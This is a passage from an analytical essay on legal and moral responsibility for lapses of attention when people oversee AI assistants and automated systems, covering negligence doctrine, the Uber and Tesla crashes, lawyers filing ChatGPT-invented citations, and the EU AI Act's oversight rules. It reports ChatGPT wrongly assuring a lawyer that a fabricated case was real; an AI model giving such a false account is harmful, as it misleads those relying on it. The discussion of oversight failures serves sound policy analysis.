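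Researchers could test Murray's view using the invoice office case. They could describe the same wrong payment to several groups and vary how long the worker had been reading, how many agents the worker was supervising, and whether the worker had chosen to use the assistant. If participants blamed the worker less as the strain rose, Murray would be right about how people assign blame.

That would not make him right about who deserves blame. Murray himself says that his account explains our judgments about unwitting wrongdoers but can't establish that anyone is to blame. Sceptics already know that most people make these judgments, but think the judgments are mostly mistaken. Murray and Vargas cite a 2016 paper whose title announces "an empirical refutation" of the principle that people ought to do something only if they can. Even if surveys show that many people reject the principle, those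 people may be wrong, particularly when they are angry about a loss.

People may also judge lapses on false assumptions. Someone who reads about a wrong amount on the 150th invoice already knows where to look, so the error seems obvious, and they may not realise how often careful people miss such errors. A respondent who believes that an attentive clerk catches every error will conclude that a clerk who missed one wasn't attentive. Telling respondents that careful clerks miss one error in ten might change their answers, which would show that the original answers rested partly on a factual mistake.

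Workers' feelings about their own responsibility are no more reliable. People who delegate may feel less responsible just when outsiders blame them more, and the two sides can't both be right about the same wrong payment. A worker who feels less responsible is just as able to open the batch, and asking them to is just as reasonable. The feeling could even add to the blame if it is why the worker never set a timer.

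## The attentive person that legal standards presuppose

When a careful worker's slip injures someone, a court has to decide who pays, even if it remains an open question whether the worker deserves blame. Judges usually compare the worker's conduct with that of an imagined person who takes ordinary care, which includes paying attention. They usually don't investigate the worker's state of mind.

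### The reasonable person

Vaughan v. Menlove, an English case of 1837, is an early example of this comparison. *The American Negligence Rule* (2019), by the law professor Mark Grady, recounts the facts. Menlove had stacked his hay so that it was likely to catch fire by itself. His neighbour warned him several times, and he replied that "he would chance it". The hay burned, and the fire destroyed the neighbour's cottages. The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to use the reasonable caution of a prudent man. Menlove objected that he shouldn't be liable for lacking "the highest order of intelligence", and that acting honestly on his own judgment should be enough. The appeal judges rejected this standard as too subjective.

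In Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks (1856), Baron Alderson defined negligence as failing to do what a reasonable man would do, or doing what a reasonable man would not. The court cleared the water company, whose hydrants had failed in an exceptional frost, because the company had no experience of how its system behaved in such cold.

Neither case was mainly about attention, but section 289 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that the American Law Institute published in 1965, mentions it explicitly. Under that section, someone should have recognised a risk if a reasonable person would have done so using the attention, perception, memory, knowledge, intelligence and judgment that such a person has. People whose own attention or memory is better than that must use what they have, but a distractible clerk can't use distractibility as an excuse.

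Courts make some allowances. Manwaring (2025), in *Inferring Culpability from Negligence*, notes that courts compare a child with a reasonable child of the same age, and that some American courts take a defendant's blindness into account. Judges also imagine the reasonable person in the defendant's surroundings, so they compare someone who missed a warning because of a loud car with a reasonable person next to the same car. The invoice worker could argue that ten hours a week of looking for rare errors is like the loud car, since it would wear down anyone's attention. That argument seems right in principle, but courts have been much readier to make allowances for noise than for long periods of monitoring, partly because they can't tell a lapse caused by fatigue from a careless one.

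### Signing without reading

Contract law treats inattention differently. In the English case L'Estrange v. Graucob (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette vending machine without reading the small print. The machine didn't work, and the small print ruled out her claim. The court held that her signature bound her whether or not she had read the document. American lawyers call a similar rule the duty to read.

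The "duty to read" in contract law determines who bears the consequences when someone agrees to a contract without reading it, with exceptions for fraud and misrepresentation. The name is misleading, because a person who doesn't read a contract has done nothing wrong and can't be sued for it. But having read 99 contracts doesn't excuse someone from the terms of a hundredth that they signed unread.

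The rule that people are bound by contracts they sign, even if they haven't read them, can survive a general move to AI assistants with little difficulty. If an assistant summarises a contract and leaves out an exclusion clause, the signer is still bound, just as if they had skimmed it. The signer could complain to the firm that sells the assistant. It is less clear whether this result is fair, because the usual justification is that the signer could have read the terms, and few people read standard terms even now.

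### The average consumer

Under European Union law, whether a commercial practice is unfair to consumers depends on how it would affect the "average consumer", who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A trader who fools only very credulous people does not break the general rule.

The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide in 2024 how observant this person is. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, explain that an Italian bank had offered borrowers insurance against risks unrelated to their loan just as they signed for it. The insurance was optional, but the Italian competition authority thought that presenting the two together led borrowers to see them as a single offer. It wanted a seven-day gap between the signatures, and it fined the bank 4.7 million euros. On appeal, an Italian court asked whether the average consumer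 should be defined more realistically, given what psychologists know about the limits of human reasoning.

The Court of Justice kept the old definition but held that cognitive biases can impair the decisions of a consumer who fits it. It added that somebody must establish that the practice would materially distort the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances, and that the mere risk of a bias is not enough. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a very cautious change with a high threshold, and expect national courts to apply it differently. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, partly approves of the ruling and partly criticises it, but thinks it allows courts to build human limitations into the model.

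The same reasoning would presumably apply to lapses of attention. Suppose a trader puts a fee at the bottom of a long page, where tired readers will miss it. Laboratory evidence that attention falls over time would show a risk, but a regulator would also need evidence about this page, perhaps from an experiment in which ordinarily careful shoppers read it and then say what they expect to pay.

### What people do and what they owe

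Either model person could describe how most people behave or set out what people owe one another. For the average consumer, the Court of Justice has mixed the two. According to Recent ECL (2024), a blog on European consumer law, the Court calls the test objective and "not statistical", but has national judges work out the consumer's "typical reaction". A survey therefore can't settle a case, but a judge who ignored how people typically behave would be misapplying the test.

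The reasonable person in negligence law is closer to a standard people are required to meet than a description of how they usually behave. In the T.J. Hooper case (1932), tugboats without working radio receivers missed warnings of a storm and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied receivers then, but the American judge Learned Hand still held the owners of these tugs liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

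If courts took the descriptive reading, a general habit of approving assistants' work unread would count as ordinary care, and people harmed by the resulting errors would lose their claims. Under the demanding reading, the standard would stay the same and more people would fall below it, so their employers would pay more compensation, buy more insurance and perhaps delegate less. The demanding reading seems better for strangers who have no say in how an office works, since they would otherwise bear the harm from a habit that saves other people time.

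That reading could also count against people who refuse to use assistants. If an assistant catches duplicate bills that clerks miss, a court could reason as Hand did about the radios and find a firm negligent for relying on clerks alone.

AI assistants could raise the standard of attention expected of consumers in a way that harms those who don't use one. Suppose 60% of shoppers use an assistant that warns them about hidden fees. One such fee still fools 5% of them and half of everyone else, or 23% of all shoppers. A judge who thinks of the typical shopper as having an assistant might find no material distortion, even though the fee fools half of those without one. EU law gives extra protection to groups who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, but shoppers without an assistant don't obviously belong to any of them.

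### The Hand formula

Hand put the demanding reading into a formula in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Someone is negligent if they leave out a precaution and

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *L* the loss if the accident happens, and *P* the probability of the accident that the precaution would have removed. This is the calculation for whether an invoice is worth checking, with other people's losses included. At the usual figures, a check costs $2 and prevents an average loss of $3.20, so the worker owes one.

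The $3.20 assumes that a check catches 80% of wrong invoices. If the worker is so tired that a check costs more than it saves, the formula doesn't require one. A worker who had worn out their attention would then owe less care than a fresh one. A court would surely avoid that result by using an attentive reader's catch rate, but then the calculation assumes an attentive person before anyone compares costs with benefits. The tired worker's fault would then be failing to rest or hand over the work.

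The formula also applies to each check separately. In a year of 50 weeks, the worker has 10,000 invoices to read, each worth checking. If their mind wanders on 200 of them, they have fallen short 200 times, and reading the other 9,800 properly does not make up for it. Manwaring quotes a leading English textbook, *Clerk & Lindsell on Torts*, which rejects the idea of an "average" standard of care and says that a lifetime of careful driving doesn't excuse the one occasion when a driver carelessly hits a pedestrian. Manwaring also discusses the criminal law theorist Andrew Simester, who points out that the standard is moderate at any one moment but demands superhuman consistency over time. The British Parliament tried to soften the standard in 2015 by telling courts to consider whether a defendant had taken "a predominantly responsible approach", but no court has applied the provision.

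### Grady on lapses

Most negligence seems to consist of such lapses, and *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (Grady, 1994) explains why careful people commit it. Grady distinguishes durable precautions, such as a fire escape, from repeated ones, such as looking out for pedestrians or counting the sponges before closing up a patient. The Hand formula works well for deciding whether to install the fire escape, and it can also be used to decide how often an airline should inspect a cargo door. But a reasonable inspector will still forget the door once or twice in a lifetime, and Grady calls this inadvertent shortfall a compliance error.

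He thinks some compliance errors are worth tolerating, because perfect consistency costs more than the individual checks added together. A tennis champion who played cautiously enough to avoid every unforced error would lose. Suppose the worker in the invoice office could halve the 200 lapses by taking ten more minutes of breaks each week. Reading those hundred invoices properly would prevent $320 of losses a year, but the breaks would cost $333. Skipping the breaks is the better choice, but each of the 200 lapses still counts as negligent under the Hand formula.

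Grady cites an estimate that a driver makes one error every two miles and has a collision once every 61,000 miles. That is about 30,000 errors for each collision, and a court considers only the error that caused it.

Courts could in theory excuse the tolerable lapses and punish the rest, but Grady argues that they don't because the two look identical. Of the year's 100 wrong invoices, about two fall among the worker's 200 lapses. The worker reads the other 98 properly and, at an 80% catch rate, still misses about 20. In principle, only the two misses that came from lapses involve a failure to check, but nobody could identify them by looking at the 22 approvals. Separating them would require the court to judge the worker's general character. Judges therefore tend to treat every proven lapse as negligence, which Grady calls a "pocket of strict liability" inside a rule that supposedly excuses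 reasonable people.

One of Grady's examples is Kehoe v. Central Park Amusement Co. (1931), in which an employee had to brake each roller-coaster car before a curve and once failed to do so. The court held that this single failure was negligence in itself. In Myers v. Beem (1985), by contrast, a lawyer forgot a filing deadline, admitted that he had "screwed up", and won before the jury. The appeal court held that lawyers need not be infallible. In 1994 Grady thought the rule in Kehoe was much more common.

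### Juries that forgive

Heald's *Mindlessness and Nondurable Precautions* (1993) had already disputed this. Heald reads the cases as showing that courts do consider the effort of remembering, and that juries may find that reasonable people forget. Grady's 2019 article moves much closer to that view. It describes American juries excusing surgeons who left instruments inside patients and drivers who ran into stopped cars, and judges letting those verdicts stand. In Minnegren v. Nozar (2016), a driver who had run a stop sign told the court that he was "only human" and had made a mistake. The jury found for him, and the California appeal court upheld the verdict because not every mistake is negligence.

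This makes the American standard less harsh than the formula suggests, though juries may still find against someone for the same slip. New York's courts are also stricter about traffic violations. Most other common-law countries no longer use juries in negligence cases, so a judge decides whether to be lenient.

A forgiving jury also has little information to go on. Grady reports that courts rarely admit evidence of a defendant's earlier errors when deciding liability, because jurors might read too much into a few unlucky ones. For example, a pharmacist who has made two mistakes may still be more accurate than most. The same practice can hurt the invoice worker, because a record of high accuracy is the best evidence that a lapse was tolerable, and a court may not consider it.

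In *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, Cooter and Porat agree that a lapse is not necessarily negligence. They argue that liability for reasonable lapses distorts the incentives of doctors, drivers and manufacturers to take care, and propose ways to correct this.

### Assistants as a test of the theory

Grady also argues that safety technology adds to the precautions people must repeat. An airliner's radar lasts for years, but it only helps if a pilot keeps looking at the screen. He uses this to explain why one court let a jury infer negligence when a commercial plane vanished in good weather, while another found too little evidence of negligence when a crab boat sank in similar conditions. The boat had few devices that anyone could forget to check, so its loss was more likely to have been an unavoidable accident.

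An AI assistant doesn't necessarily increase the number of precautions a person must repeat. A clerk who types in 200 invoices must enter each one correctly, and a clerk who checks an assistant's 200 entries must read each one, so both must take 200 precautions. The number rises when the firm uses the time saved to process more invoices or run more agents. It also rises when an agent asks for permission at every step, because each request is another chance to be negligent through inattention.

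The number could fall again in two ways. If the assistant became so reliable that ordinary invoices were no longer worth checking, leaving one unread would no longer be negligent under the formula. The firm could also install software that blocks any payment to an account not on file. This is a durable precaution, though someone must still update the file and respond to blocked payments. Grady accepts, with qualifications, that a technology can become good enough to weaken the inference that an accident was somebody's fault.

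The invoice office is an imperfect test, because a supplier whose payment was misdirected would normally just claim the debt, and courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. Grady's analysis matters more in practice where a missed error injures someone, as when a pharmacist checks doses that an assistant has entered. The pharmacist's employer would usually have to compensate the patient for the pharmacist's negligence. Grady's later article separates a single lapse from a bad plan, such as a surgeon's decision never to count sponges, and courts judge plans by comparing costs with benefits. An employer who schedules hours of uninterrupted checking has made a plan, and the patient's lawyer might find it easier to challenge than the lapse, because there is no need to prove what the pharmacist was thinking about at the time. Legislatures can also require a plan,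 as the EU's AI Act will for people who oversee certain high-risk systems.

### Punishing people for not noticing

Damages compensate a victim, and insurance often covers them. Criminal punishment also condemns the offender, so a conviction usually requires a guilty state of mind, such as an intention to cause harm or awareness of a risk. Negligence is an exception. Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote as a guide for state legislatures, people act negligently if they should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Their failure to perceive it must also be a "gross deviation" from the care of a reasonable person. Someone who consciously disregards the risk is reckless, which is more serious.

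*Minding Negligence* discusses a Texas driver, Jeri Dawn Montgomery, who was talking on her phone in 2008 when she noticed she was passing her highway entrance. She cut across in front of a pickup truck and caused a crash that killed a passenger in a third vehicle. The court convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, finding that she should have realised the danger but hadn't. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan object to such convictions because they think the state should punish people only for choices they have fair control over. On Hart's capacity view, it was enough that she could have noticed the danger and had a fair opportunity to do so.

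*Minding Negligence* offers a different defence, in which the driver did have a relevant state of mind. She was taking in her speed, the traffic and the lane she wanted, and using this information to steer, although she didn't recognise that together they posed a danger. This defence works for a driver in the middle of a manoeuvre, and it would also cover a pharmacist who reads a dose and approves it without noticing that it is too high. It would not cover a pharmacist who forgets to open the file.

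Simester justifies liability for negligence by treating it as evidence of a fault, because people who fail to notice a serious risk to others often don't care enough about them. He prefers the criminal law to require gross negligence, since it makes us more confident that the person is culpable at all. Manwaring doubts that this helps, because even a glaring failure isn't direct evidence of what the defendant was thinking, and people forget things they care about deeply, including their own medical appointments.

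A glaring miss may be stronger evidence of carelessness than Manwaring allows. Suppose again that one worker in ten is careless, and that careless workers overlook one glaring error in ten while careful workers overlook one in 200. Careless workers then account for about 69% of the glaring misses, although careful workers accounted for most of the ordinary ones. Requiring gross negligence therefore improves the odds of punishing the right person. But if courts convicted on the miss alone, nearly a third of those convicted would be careful people, which is far too many for a criminal sentence.

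Sifferd and Fagan (2021), in *Author's Reply*, give a further, forward-looking reason for punishing negligence. They discuss Bert, a father who seems to have forgotten that it was his weekend with his two young children and flew to Las Vegas, leaving them alone. The Illinois offence required him to have left them "knowingly", but the judge convicted him anyway. Sifferd and Fagan argue that criminal law draws attention to society's moral rules and can strengthen people's capacity to act responsibly. Punishment can't deter someone who doesn't know they are doing anything wrong, but it can influence what people do beforehand, such as keeping a calendar or putting the phone in the glovebox before setting off. That is a reason to punish people who neglected such steps, but not to punish someone who took them and forgot anyway.

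## Legal duties to watch over automated systems

Negligence law mostly leaves people to work out what needs their attention. Other rules require a particular person to watch a machine or check its output, and they differ in how much attention they demand. Responding to an alarm within a few seconds is a much easier duty than staying alert for an hour in case something goes wrong and no alarm sounds.

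### Looking away from the road in Germany

Since 2017 Germany's road traffic act has covered cars that can drive themselves for part of a journey. Section 1b, reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, lets the driver turn away from the traffic and the controls while the system is driving. The driver must stay receptive enough to take over without delay when the system prompts them to, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using it no longer hold. This permission applies only to cars that can detect when the driver must take over and give enough warning. Looking away while using ordinary driver assistance can still be negligent.

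The law firm Noerr interpreted the bill to mean that drivers could not sleep, and also could not read a newspaper, watch films on a tablet or write tweets, because such distractions could undermine their readiness to take over.

Experiments suggest that this reading could backfire. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), the federal government's evaluation of the law, describes test-track drives in which people with nothing else to do became markedly tired after about 20 minutes. In a simulator study, nearly half of the participants were tired after about half an hour, and about a quarter became very tired or briefly fell asleep. Tired drivers braked too hard when they took over, steered badly and crashed more often. People who had an interesting activity during the drive tired more slowly or not at all. A driver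 who watches the motorway for an hour, as Noerr's reading seems to require, may therefore be less ready to take over than one who watches a film, though the film also reduces awareness of the traffic.

Drivers also need time to take over. In one simulator study, people who had eight seconds' warning did about as well on average as people driving manually, although some still made mistakes. With five or six seconds, tired drivers reacted faster but controlled the car less well. In eight seconds, a car travels 289 metres at 130 km/h and 133 metres at 60 km/h. The first international rules for such systems covered motorway driving at up to 60 km/h. They require the car to keep driving during the handover and to stop safely if the driver doesn't respond.

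Most people can meet the duties described so far, which are to stay awake and respond to an alarm. The duty to respond to obvious circumstances is harder to meet because it applies even when no alarm sounds. A driver who may look away must still notice whatever is obvious, and it is unclear what is obvious to someone who is lawfully looking at something else. The German federal government leaves this to case-by-case judgment, and explains "without delay" as without culpable hesitation. In 2017 the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, complained in a paper published by the Bundestag that the bill shifted the remaining risks heavily onto the driver. The lawyer Appt, in a news report by the firm Pinsent Masons, doubted that even well-informed drivers could reliably stay within a car's "intended use" if that term meant something different for each model.

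### The operator of Uber's test car

Uber's test operators in Arizona had a much more demanding duty than drivers under the German rules, whose cars must warn them in time, because the operators had to notice danger themselves. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

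The investigators concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone, and that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. They described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against complacency. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings of its operators.

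Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, published in the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, treats the crash as an example of the vigilance decrement. But Htin also says that Vasquez was streaming a television show. Fading attention doesn't explain her decision to start one, so the investigators' word, complacency, fits better. The cause of her distraction matters less to Uber's responsibility, because the company could have foreseen either problem. It had put one person alone in a car that usually drove itself, and could have found out from its own recordings whether operators were watching the road.

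### The Florida verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

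In August 2025 a Miami jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. It assigned McGee most of the fault for failing in his duty to watch the road, but did not accept that this duty relieved Tesla of responsibility for how the system worked and how the company presented it.

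A crucial question is whether McGee would have reached for the phone in an ordinary car. Drivers do that without any automation. If he would have done so too, a false sense of security didn't cause the crash, though a better system might still have prevented it. If he reached for it because he thought the car would handle the intersection, Tesla's design and marketing matter much more.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation. The appeal was still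 pending on 9 November 2026, when Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers who use AI assistants check a finished document at their own pace before they sign it. The best-known failure of this checking came in Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT for the research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. Six of them did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the six was real, and it had answered yes. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers and the court couldn't find them. He did not consider using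 a reliable AI tool improper in itself.

Courts had settled who must check a brief long before AI assistants existed. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. In Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group (1989), the Supreme Court held that the signer can't leave this to a trusted subordinate or a partner, because by signing, the lawyer also certifies having personally exercised judgment. A lawyer can therefore delegate the research to an assistant but remains responsible for it.

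England's High Court reached the same result in Ayinde v. Haringey (2025), which it decided together with a second case. In the first, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, a solicitor had relied on his client's own research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court said that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or relied on someone else's, and compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. It referred the lawyers to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings. It also said that in future it would ask whether the leaders of chambers and law firms had taken practical measures to prevent such errors, which places part of the duty on the organisation.

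Courts are strict partly because judges rely on what lawyers tell them. In Lacey v. State Farm (2025), a retired judge deciding disputes over evidence found that about nine of the 27 citations in a brief were wrong. He wrote that the cases had persuaded him until he looked them up, and he ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. In Johnson v. Dunn (2025), a federal judge in Alabama thought fines were not deterring lawyers. She removed three lawyers from the case, two of whom had not used ChatGPT themselves, and referred them to the state's regulators.

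Opposing lawyers can miss invented cases too. In Noland v. Land of the Free (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The court refused to award the other side its legal costs because that side's lawyers had not reported the fabrications to the court.

Lawyers can meet this duty much more easily than a test operator can keep watching a road. Looking up 27 citations at five minutes each takes two and a quarter hours, the lawyer chooses when to do it, and even a tired lawyer will notice when a case can't be found. Noticing that a real case doesn't support the point is harder. Suppose a lawyer cites 1,500 cases a year, the assistant gets 2% of them wrong, and a careful reading catches 99% of the errors. The chance of catching all 30 errors is 74%, so about one careful lawyer in four would file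 at least one bad citation each year. Rule 11 allows for this because it requires a reasonable inquiry, not a perfect brief. The lawyers in these cases got into trouble because they, or the colleagues they relied on, had not checked.

### Overseers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers a much wider range of work. It classes some systems as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect problems, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

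When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each reviewer independently caught 80% of false matches, together they would catch 96%. But automation bias affects teams too, so both may make the same mistake.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postpones these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August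 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Neither article makes the individual overseer personally liable for missing an error. The legal duties fall on the provider and the deployer, which differs from the rules for drivers and lawyers. The overseer could still face discipline from the employer or a negligence claim under national law.

The provision on automation bias is the weakest part. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent this bias, so telling overseers about it is unlikely to be enough. Article 26 also doesn't mention time. If an organisation assigns one qualified person to review 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, that person has 72 seconds for each. If a proper review takes six minutes, they can do 80 a day, so four in five decisions would not get one, even though the overseer has the competence,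 training and authority. A regulator could read "support" in Article 26 to include enough time, and the requirement that oversight be effective is a reason to do so.

Human oversight can also make decisions worse. In Dell'Acqua's experiment on recruiting, a kind of work the Act covers, people using the 85% accurate AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. Accuracy isn't the only purpose of oversight, since a person can notice discrimination or an unusual case that the accuracy figure doesn't reflect. But a law requiring that a person be able to override the system doesn't ensure that overrides will improve the result.

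### Presence without capacity

Htin's main criticism is that laws require people to be present without making sure that they can oversee anything. A legislator who requires people to do something they can't reliably do in effect requires them to breach their duty. Htin gives the example of a hospital AI that detects tumours from patterns in the pixels that no doctor can see. The doctor can't verify the result, so the burden in the Hand formula becomes practically infinite and failing to verify can't be negligent.

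That is right about checking each scan by eye. But the hospital could compare the AI's results with later biopsies and repeat a test when the stakes are high. These precautions take finite resources, though the hospital largely decides whether to use them, not the doctor reading the scan.

Other evidence in the article is weaker. In a 2016 experiment, everyone in a simulated fire followed a robot towards a blocked exit, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier. This shows that people can trust a machine too much in an emergency, but it doesn't test whether trained overseers can detect errors during ordinary work. Htin's stronger example is the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air flight 182, whose trained pilots failed for several minutes to notice that the automatic engine control had malfunctioned.

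When oversight fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), drawing on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over a system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge" and describes social workers who use prediction software in child welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, but also blame them if they follow the software and it is biased.

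Vasquez is the clearest case of a crumple zone, since she alone was prosecuted although investigators also found serious failings at Uber. That doesn't make her blameless, because she could have put the phone away. The Florida jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla rather than putting it all on McGee. That verdict may have been easier to reach because the plaintiffs had a strong reason to show the jury what Tesla had done. In a criminal trial of one operator, nobody has a similar reason to establish the company's share of the fault.

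The invoice worker could easily become a crumple zone, because the approval log records the worker's name beside every wrong payment but not the manager's target of 200 invoices a week.

### Moving duties to deployers and developers

Htin proposes three duties to correct this. The first would make a deployer negligent if it assigned a person to oversee a system without designing the work around what people can do. For instance, software could prompt a judge to write down reasons before it displays a risk score, so that the score doesn't influence the judge's first opinion. The deployer would also have to train people on how the system fails, and choose systems that indicate when their outputs are uncertain. The AI Act already requires some of this, but Htin's proposal would also let an injured person rely on a failure to meet these requirements in a negligence claim.

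The second duty would fall on developers. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risks. A developer can usually make a system easier to oversee more easily than thousands of users can each compensate for an obscure one. The drawback is that a developer could follow a standard on paper, and have the records to rebut the presumption, but still sell a system that people can't supervise, just as a worker can click "approve" without reading.

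The third duty, which both would share, is to monitor systems after release, fix known faults and report failures to a central database. An unforeseeable failure would become foreseeable once it had been reported often enough, and a developer who then ignored it would be negligent. The database would also give courts better figures for the probability of harm in the Hand formula. However, it would contain few of the silent errors that overseers miss, because someone has to notice a failure before it can be reported.

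In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, the lawyer Matthias Artzt and the AI researcher John deVadoss argue that the law should focus more on who gave the system its authority than on whether a person was involved in the process. An organisation that lets an agent act without prior review would take on legal duties because of that choice. It would have to limit the agent's authority in advance and agree with its partners on who is responsible for what. Artzt and deVadoss would still require human review above clear thresholds, but count it as meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm.

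This test would hold the invoice worker's employer responsible before the worker, and Uber before Vasquez. The answer is less clear for McGee, who switched Autopilot on himself but had no say in how it worked. A lawyer who practises alone and uses ChatGPT would remain fully responsible. The test therefore protects employees much more than people who choose their own assistants, which seems fair, since those people can also choose how much to delegate.

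Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, explains why better human monitoring isn't enough. Agents may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and it can be hard to judge the quality of, say, a business decision even with full information. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price on the oddity of having people monitor systems "designed to improve on human performance". Other AI agents could do some of the monitoring, but they may fail in similar ways, and a monitoring system that people trust could make a failure more damaging. Monitoring also only identifies problems, so somebody must have the power and a reason to act on them.

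### The case for keeping the user liable

Kolt also gives a reason to keep people liable. Fines and prison deter people because they value money and freedom, and AI agents don't value either by default. A legal penalty therefore has to fall on a person or a company to have any effect. The user is often the one who knows what is at stake in a particular case. The company that sells an invoice assistant can't know that one supplier will go bankrupt if its payment is late.

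The briefs supporting Tesla also argue that a user who ignores clear instructions should not be able to pass the consequences on. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law group whose brief deals only with punitive damages, points out that McGee admitted looking down, reaching for his phone and speeding, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers to stay attentive. It also argues that Tesla complied with industry standards, tried to reduce misuse, and would have less reason to develop safety features if courts punished it. Kang (2026), in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, reports that a manufacturers' association argues the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent drivers' recklessness. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) opposes any duty to install safety features that are not yet standard.

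Complying with industry standards protects a company better against punitive damages than against liability. Punitive damages require much worse conduct than ordinary carelessness, and a company that does what its competitors do has seldom behaved that badly. But Judge Hand held the tugboat owners liable although few others carried radios, and a carmaker that knows drivers look away could also be liable despite following industry practice. The warnings are also less persuasive if the company's marketing contradicted them. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that the jury had enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that a lawyers' association on their side argues that liability encourages companies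 to make safer products.

Liability also affects how carefully the user checks. For a self-employed bookkeeper using the invoice assistant at the usual figures, checking all 200 invoices costs $400 a week and prevents $640 of losses. If the vendor had to pay for every error, the bookkeeper would gain nothing by checking and would stop, although checking saves $240 a week overall. If the bookkeeper bore 67% of the losses, as McGee did, checking would save them $429 a week, slightly more than it costs. If their share fell below 62.5%, checking would cost them more than it saved.

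A court could avoid this problem by holding the bookkeeper fully liable for any loss that a reasonable check would have prevented, and the vendor liable for all other losses. It would then have to decide how many invoices a person can reasonably check in a week.

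## Making work depend less on unbroken attention

If nobody can read 200 invoices a week without lapses, an employer can try to keep the reader more alert or give them less to read. The second option needs no new software or willpower, so it makes sense to start there.

### Reading 40 invoices instead of 200

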